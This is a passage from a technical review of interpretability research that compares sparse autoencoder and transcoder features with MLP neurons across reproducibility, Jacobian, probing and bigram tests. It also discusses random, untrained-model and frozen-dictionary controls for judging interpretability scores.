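If a feature reflects something in the model, a second training run from different random weights should learn it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs. They paired the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoders and its decoders had a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

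Features that appear in just one run can still be interpretable. In a smaller model, one such feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 on detection. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated explanation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with top-k transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

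| Features in the transcoder | Recur in a second run | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At every transcoder width, about 90% of neuron features recur. Of the other features, about 9% recur in the narrowest transcoder and 1% in the widest. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 after splitting by sign, so even a million transcoder features yield only about as many stable units as the MLP already has. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening a transcoder is a poor way to find new stable features.

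The two totals are similar partly by coincidence, though, since fewer than half of the 22,000 recurring features match a neuron. Wider transcoders do find new stable features. The number of recurring features that don't match a neuron grows with each increase in width, but a transcoder with about 32 times as many features has only about five times as many of these, 11,500 compared with 2,200.

The result also depends heavily on the type of transcoder. Most of the public transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's survey are JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold and activations below it become zero. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred in a second run, and only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they can't explain the more than 50,000 stable features that have no single-neuron counterpart. I think this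 is the most serious gap in their case that neuron features are the only consistent structure transcoders learn.

The finding that features unlike any neuron barely change during training also depends on the type of transcoder. In a top-k transcoder, the encoders of these features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while those of neuron-like features kept almost none. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that fired at all had moved far from their starting values, including those unlike any neuron.

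A feature that fails to recur across training runs is not necessarily arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAE features that rarely recur individually still concentrate in subspaces that recur. Suppose the activations for a group of related concepts fill a plane. One run might describe the plane with two perpendicular features, and another with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. No feature would recur at a cosine similarity threshold above 0.71, but both runs would have found the same plane.

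Imperfect training is another possible cause. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a student MLP with the same design and width as an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, only 73% of the original neurons had a match at the 0.7 threshold, so a trained copy can miss units that exist in the model.

### The MLP's local behaviour

The stability test compares transcoders with each other, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared them with the MLP's computation. The Jacobian of an MLP is a matrix that gives how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For an MLP and a transcoder on a given token, the Jacobians are

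$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i w_{\text{down},i}\,(\nabla_x h_i)^\top, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^\top ,$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder of feature $f$. To compare two such matrices, they treat each as a long vector and take the cosine similarity. In Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the remaining features about 0.05. In the late layers of the six Gemma transcoders they tested, the same number of top neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

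A feature that combines several active neurons can do as well on this test as a copy of one neuron, even though $J_{\text{MLP}}$ is a sum over neurons. Suppose four neurons are active, with perpendicular reading directions, perpendicular writing directions and equal strengths. A copy of one neuron has a similarity of 0.5 with their Jacobian, and so does a feature whose encoder and decoder are equal mixtures of all four. The low score of the remaining features therefore suggests that few of them correspond to small groups of neurons that fire together.

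However, Jacobians describe only the effects of small changes in the input, and switching a feature off is a large change. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 87 of the 131,000 features in a transcoder write into the same part of the output space as those neurons. Removing all 87 lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as low as the 23.6% measured after removing the neurons.

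Of the 87 features, 63 had decoders close to a neuron's, and removing only those lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artifacts of incomplete training, but this further drop suggests they may well serve as backups.

### Neurons and transcoders head to head

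A transcoder should reconstruct the MLP's output and keep the model's predictions the same when it replaces the MLP, but improving one doesn't always improve the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure reconstruction by the fraction of the output's variance left unexplained, and the change in predictions by KL divergence. Neurons pruned to the top $k$ did badly on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained fraction was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

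They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned MLP's output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b ,$$

where $y$ is the output from the top neurons alone. The map starts as the identity, and its training rewards both accurate reconstruction and unchanged predictions. After this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although their unexplained variance was still much higher. Extra correction terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

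The comparison is uneven because the transcoders don't seem to have had a similar correction. Training them briefly on the model's predictions might lower their KL divergence too. The result is good evidence that a few dozen neurons per token can replace an MLP, but weaker evidence that they do so better than a transcoder.

An older comparison favoured transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 37. They kept only the layer 10 neurons or transcoder features that varied most across 100 such prompts and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better, and it took many more neurons to match its performance. Adding the 24th feature, which made all years more likely by about the same amount, caused a sharp drop in performance. But ranking units by variance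 can select neurons that have little effect on the answer, so this comparison may understate how well neurons can do.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured interpretability with sort tests. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is given ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decides which of the two units a new passage activates. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when all passages came from their strongest activations, but scored lower when the example passages came from the whole range of activations.

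This test is fairly lenient towards polysemantic units. If a neuron responds to both recipes and tax law, its ten passages will probably include some of each, and the judge can assign a new recipe correctly unless the other unit also responds to recipes. The study had no systematic human ratings to check against, so the claim that neurons are about as interpretable at their strongest activations depends on an easy test with an automated judge.

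Neurons also outperformed transcoder features at sparse probing on 113 classification tasks, with topics such as sentiment, toxicity and programming code. Across nine model-transcoder pairs, the best single neuron, split by sign, had an average AUC 0.03 to 0.07 higher than the best single feature. For probes that used 16 units, the lead shrank to between 0.01 and 0.03. Transcoders offer many more candidates, so the neurons' lead can't come from having more units to choose from.

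### Bigrams and the word "red"

Transcoders had a clear advantage at detecting specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases such as "public health", using counterexamples that contained only one of the two words. For each phrase, they chose the best single unit from the first six layers and checked whether the passage that activated it most strongly contained the phrase.

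| Units | Strongest passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, public transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary top-k transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

A Matryoshka transcoder is trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary also work on their own. Transcoders differ greatly from one another, so the advantage depends on training and doesn't come automatically with a sparse dictionary. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture of experts with far more neurons per layer than the other two models, which may let some of its neurons specialize in single phrases.

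Neurons also seemed good at this task when judged only by AUC, averaging 0.988. A unit can therefore separate a phrase from carefully chosen counterexamples even though it activates most strongly on something else. The sparse probing results have the same problem, since a neuron that scores best there may only correlate with the concept.

The bigram results are consistent with the earlier example of "social security", which several polysemantic neurons in an early layer represent together, and with the scarcity of neuron features in many early layers. But a transcoder might learn common phrases because they help it reconstruct the output, even if the model doesn't treat each phrase as a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such features.

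In another example, a transcoder separates the meanings of polysemantic neurons. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in layer 22, none of which is specific to the colour:

- One fires on "red" but also on "transparent".
- One fires on many colour words and on "color" itself.
- One fires on words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

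A top-k transcoder has features whose strongest activations are all on the word "red". The decoder of one of these features is about 0.68 times the first neuron's, plus 0.38 times the second's and small amounts of two others. This mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The colour neuron seems to help separate "red" from "transparent". The public Gemma transcoder did less well on the same prompt. Its circuit contained only copies of the three neurons, and the copy of the first still fired on both "red" and "transparent".

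This is a single prompt, but many features do seem to pick out part of a neuron's activity. When a feature fires in the public Gemma transcoder for this layer, the neuron with the most similar weights is among the 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. To test whether these features separate a neuron's meanings, Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped the strong activations of 50 neurons by which feature fired. With groups from the best transcoder, a language model could tell two groups from the same neuron apart 94% of the time. With groups made by simple clustering of the other neurons' activations, it did about as well, at 93%. The neurons do have several distinguishable meanings, but separating them may not require a transcoder.

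### Neuron directions in the MLP output

In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in two SAEs that they trained on the MLP output of layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 features. Each feature's encoder and decoder vectors are both directions in the output space, so they compared both with each neuron's output direction. They also lowered the threshold to 0.5.

By this looser definition, 4.4% of the features matched a neuron, and these accounted for 19% of activations. They recurred in the second run 83% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others, and made up 76% of all recurring features. So individual neurons are detectable in a space whose coordinates should be nearly arbitrary, probably because the MLP output is a weighted sum of the neurons' writing directions, with a few large weights on each token. There are 10,240 of these directions in 2,560 dimensions,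 so they can't all be axes, but a sparse dictionary can learn them. They also rotate with the space, which is consistent with the rotation argument.

A dictionary that only recovered neurons would therefore add almost nothing in the hidden layer, where neurons are already the native axes. It could add a lot at the MLP output, where a neuron's direction improves on the native coordinates. This may partly explain why SAE features gave much smaller circuits than MLP output coordinates did, but not much smaller circuits than neurons did.

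Residual stream features might also reproduce single neurons, since every earlier MLP writes into the stream. But the stream also contains the embedding and the attention outputs, and neurons from different layers may combine into features that match no single neuron. Templeton and colleagues found that most features in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet correlated at most weakly with any earlier neuron, which suggests that few were copies. However, they compared activations rather than weights, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't look for neuron features in residual stream SAEs.

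If dictionaries are reproducible because they contain copies of neurons, SAEs for MLPs should share more features across training runs than SAEs for the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found this in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

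## Random controls and what interpretability scores can show

Dictionary features score higher than residual coordinates on many interpretability measures, but the scores alone don't show why. The advantage may reflect features that the model learned. It may also come from the dictionary's sparsity, from searching through many units, or from regularities in the text that would appear in any network's activations. Random controls can help separate these explanations, but "random baseline" can mean any of three different experiments.

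| Control | Random part | Learned parts | What a clear win over the control rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | the axis | the model | that any axis would score as well |
| Untrained model | the model's weights | the dictionary | that text and architecture alone produce the score |
| Frozen dictionary | some of the dictionary's weights | the model and the rest of the dictionary | that the score doesn't depend on learning the frozen part |

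A tie is less informative than a win, because two sets of units can be very different and still have the same average on an insensitive score.

### Random directions in BERT

The best-known warning about random directions in language models predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of a special token at its start. They call this vector's 768 entries neurons, but the entries are coordinates of the residual stream. For a given coordinate or random direction, they took the ten sentences with the highest values in one dataset. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each set of sentences, without knowing whether it contained the top ten or a random selection.

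Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 coordinates (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). The top sentences did have something in common, but the native axes had no advantage. (With samples this small, a difference of about 20 points either way could easily have gone unnoticed.)

The patterns also changed with the dataset. For coordinate 221, the top sentences among Quora questions were about the meanings of songs, those in Wikipedia passages were about dated historical events, and those in novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

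Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and sentences on similar topics are close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction itself has no meaning. But some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of coordinate-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the coordinate in all four datasets, far more often than expected by chance.

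The study is now mainly of historical interest because later methods test explanations on new text, often across the whole activation range. It still points to a useful difference, which is that any direction has ten top sentences in any dataset, while a dictionary feature can stay at zero throughout a dataset that lacks its concept.

Sparsity alone doesn't seem to make a direction easy to describe. *SAE-Audit* (2026) made an SAE and a set of random directions equally sparse by keeping only the 24 largest activations of each on every token. The SAE features still scored higher in tests of how well they could be named. This agrees with the ratings described earlier, in which an untrained SAE on a trained model scored hardly better than random explanations.

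### Dictionaries for untrained models

A dictionary can learn directions that are easy to describe without learning anything about what the model does. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained top-k SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 features per dimension and 32 active features per token. They compared the trained models with three randomized versions:

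- the original weights before any training
- Gaussian noise in place of all weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
- the same noise in place of all weights except the embedding and the final prediction matrix

They also included a control that should fail, in which they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

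The main score was the AUC for fuzzing, averaged over 100 features per SAE. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The randomized versions' reconstruction measures were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. In the smallest model, however, the randomized versions scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models grew.

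Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which are easier to classify. The size of Pythia's vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, may matter here. The SAEs for the smallest model have about 33,000 features and those for the largest about 262,000, so only the larger dictionaries have room for a separate feature for every token.

An untrained network can still have interpretable directions because its input does. Suppose a vector $x$ is a sparse mixture of features $z$ with directions in a matrix $D$, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

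$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon ,$$

which is a mixture of the same sparse features along new directions. A dictionary could recover these features even if $W$ is random. Random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. In a toy experiment, the outputs of an untrained MLP were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely even when its inputs were plain noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

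To find out what kinds of features the SAEs had learned, they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t .$$

A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. Entropy tended to be lower in the randomized models and didn't rise with depth, so their features fired mostly on one or a few tokens. Such features should score well, because an explanation like "fires on the word 'file'" is easy to write and test.

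Heap and colleagues propose entropy as a rough proxy for how abstract a feature is, but entropy alone can't identify abstract features. The noise control had consistently high entropy, although its features had no consistent meaning.

### Real features behind insensitive scores

Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, which can be the same for a dictionary of word detectors and one that also contains features for irony or legal reasoning. They don't claim that SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features. The low entropy of the randomized models' features suggests that dictionaries from randomized and trained models do differ in this way.

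Tests with more demanding targets separate trained models from random ones more easily. SAEs on the shuffled protein model matched no biological concepts. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transformers in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They point out that chess differs from language, where meaningful concepts tend to be rare and so suit a sparse dictionary even when the model is untrained.

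Reproducibility is another way to tell them apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 can also reach high detection scores, but that their features don't recur when training starts from a different seed. This is somewhat surprising if most of these features are word detectors, since one might expect the same words to come up each time. Perhaps a dictionary with fewer features than there are tokens in the vocabulary has to group some tokens together, and groups them differently in each run.

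Dictionaries trained on the same model also differ in how reproducible their features are. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the training data for four kinds of SAE from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its final level with much less than the full data, but features kept becoming more reproducible as data was added. For one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed a strict matching test rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran the SAEBench metrics on SAEs at several points in training and found that some scores got worse as training went on, which makes those metrics poor evidence for or against any basis.

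Reproducibility isn't a complete test, though, since features that recur can still be trivial.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the dictionary instead. They used the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama 3 8B (layer 16), with 32 features per dimension. They compared ordinary SAEs with three variants:

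- **Frozen decoder:** Each feature writes in a fixed random direction. Training still determines when it fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The writing directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder trains freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** Each feature reads along a fixed random direction. Training still sets its threshold and its writing direction.

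In the headline results, the frozen dictionaries score close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, the probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen one. The table gives the underlying results for layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active features. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a version of the top-k rule that selects the largest activations across a batch of tokens.

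| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No variant matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all layers, models and variants, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-unit probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In layer 19 of Gemma, for example, one trained SAE scored 0.813 on single-unit probing, compared with 0.736 for its best frozen variant.

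Much of the remaining performance comes from the parts that still train. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. A good score therefore shows that a feature can fire on a coherent set of texts while writing in an arbitrary direction, not that random features are interpretable.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for that question, and it does much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88.

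The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given true feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. However, a vector can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction $d$ while moving towards any perpendicular direction $u$:

$$v = 0.8\,d + 0.6\,u .$$

Its similarity with $u$ is then 0.6, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each feature can therefore align substantially with something real, though it can't match it exactly. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with $u$, the probing score fell slightly to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. Both are still surprisingly high, which supports the claim that high scores don't require accurate writing directions.

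The editing results need a different baseline. The score is the average of cause and isolation, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, all dictionaries, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. None of those edits worked well, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good for editing. But in layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing, while the soft-frozen decoder kept all of it.

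### Known features in artificial data

The true features of a real model are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial data in which each point was a mixture of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, then counted how many true directions closely matched a decoder direction.

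In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The ordinary top-k SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9%, while the BatchTopK SAE found close matches for 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

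The test may be harder than recovering features from a real residual stream, because it packs so many active features into so few dimensions. If every active feature has strength 1, reading along an inactive feature's direction gives a random value with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, due to overlap with the active ones. About 40 inactive features would read above 1, twice the number of active features. With 160 active features out of 73,728 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives only about 5. However, the artificial features occur independently of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real data to make recovery harder.

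Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the top-k SAE did well with equally common features. But the top-k SAE may not do as well on real models, since frozen versions of it also came close to the trained one on Gemma.

### Controls in the hidden layer

These results mostly concern the residual stream. For the MLP hidden layer, Bricken and colleagues ran the untrained-model control in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which keeps the distribution of weights but destroys what the model learned. They then trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's hidden layer.

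Many of the new features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation of these. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also distinguished the trained one-layer model from the random one.

This might suggest that scores are more trustworthy in the hidden layer, but the model's size is a more likely reason. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest model, using the residual stream. Nobody seems to have run the same control on the hidden layer of a large model. (The random transformer in Ye and colleagues' benchmark provides scores for untrained neurons, but not for a dictionary trained on them.)

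Bricken and colleagues also gave an argument that doesn't need a random model. Their dictionary learned only from hidden-layer activations, never from the down-projection or the final prediction matrix, so it had no information about a feature's effects. If a feature fires on base64 text and also makes base64 tokens more likely to come next, that match must come from the model. This makes the next-token test described earlier better evidence of learned features than a description of when they fire.

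No one appears to have run the frozen-dictionary control on the hidden layer. Korznikov and colleagues say their procedure would also work for transcoders, but they haven't tried it and don't claim that the gaps would be the same.

### What a large gain over coordinates can mean

The controls suggest that a dictionary's gain in the residual stream has different sources on different scores. Sparse random directions do poorly on naming tests, so the dictionary must learn when its features should fire. Probing instead picks the best unit among tens of thousands. With a frozen encoder, the best single feature in layer 12 of Gemma still got about 62% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. A large gain over coordinates on a probing benchmark may therefore come in large part from the number of candidates and much less from the learned directions.

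Even a gain that depends on the SAE's learned directions could appear in an untrained model. Before training, residual coordinates are arbitrary axes, so they should score about as badly as random directions. An SAE on the same model can score well by recovering which token is present, so the measured gain $G(\text{residual})$ could be large even though the model has learned nothing. The rotation argument allows for this because it concerns the orientation of the axes and doesn't require the features to come from training.

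In the small Pythia model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, dictionary features outscored residual coordinates by the most in the early layers. Heap and colleagues found that features in trained Pythia models are also most token-specific in early layers. Part of the early gain may therefore come from features for individual words, which are easy to explain and would also appear in an untrained model.

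The same problem could inflate the gain in the hidden layer, where Bricken and colleagues found single-token features in their shuffled model. It therefore isn't clear whether it makes the contrast between the two locations look larger or smaller. To find out, one could measure the gain at each location in both a trained model and an untrained copy, then subtract:

$$G_{\text{learned}} = (D-B)_{\text{trained}} - (D-B)_{\text{untrained}} .$$

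Discarding every feature that an untrained copy of the model also has would probably remove too much. A trained model represents which token it is reading, and its later layers can use that information. A feature for the word "file" can therefore be a real feature of the trained model, even if an untrained copy has one too.
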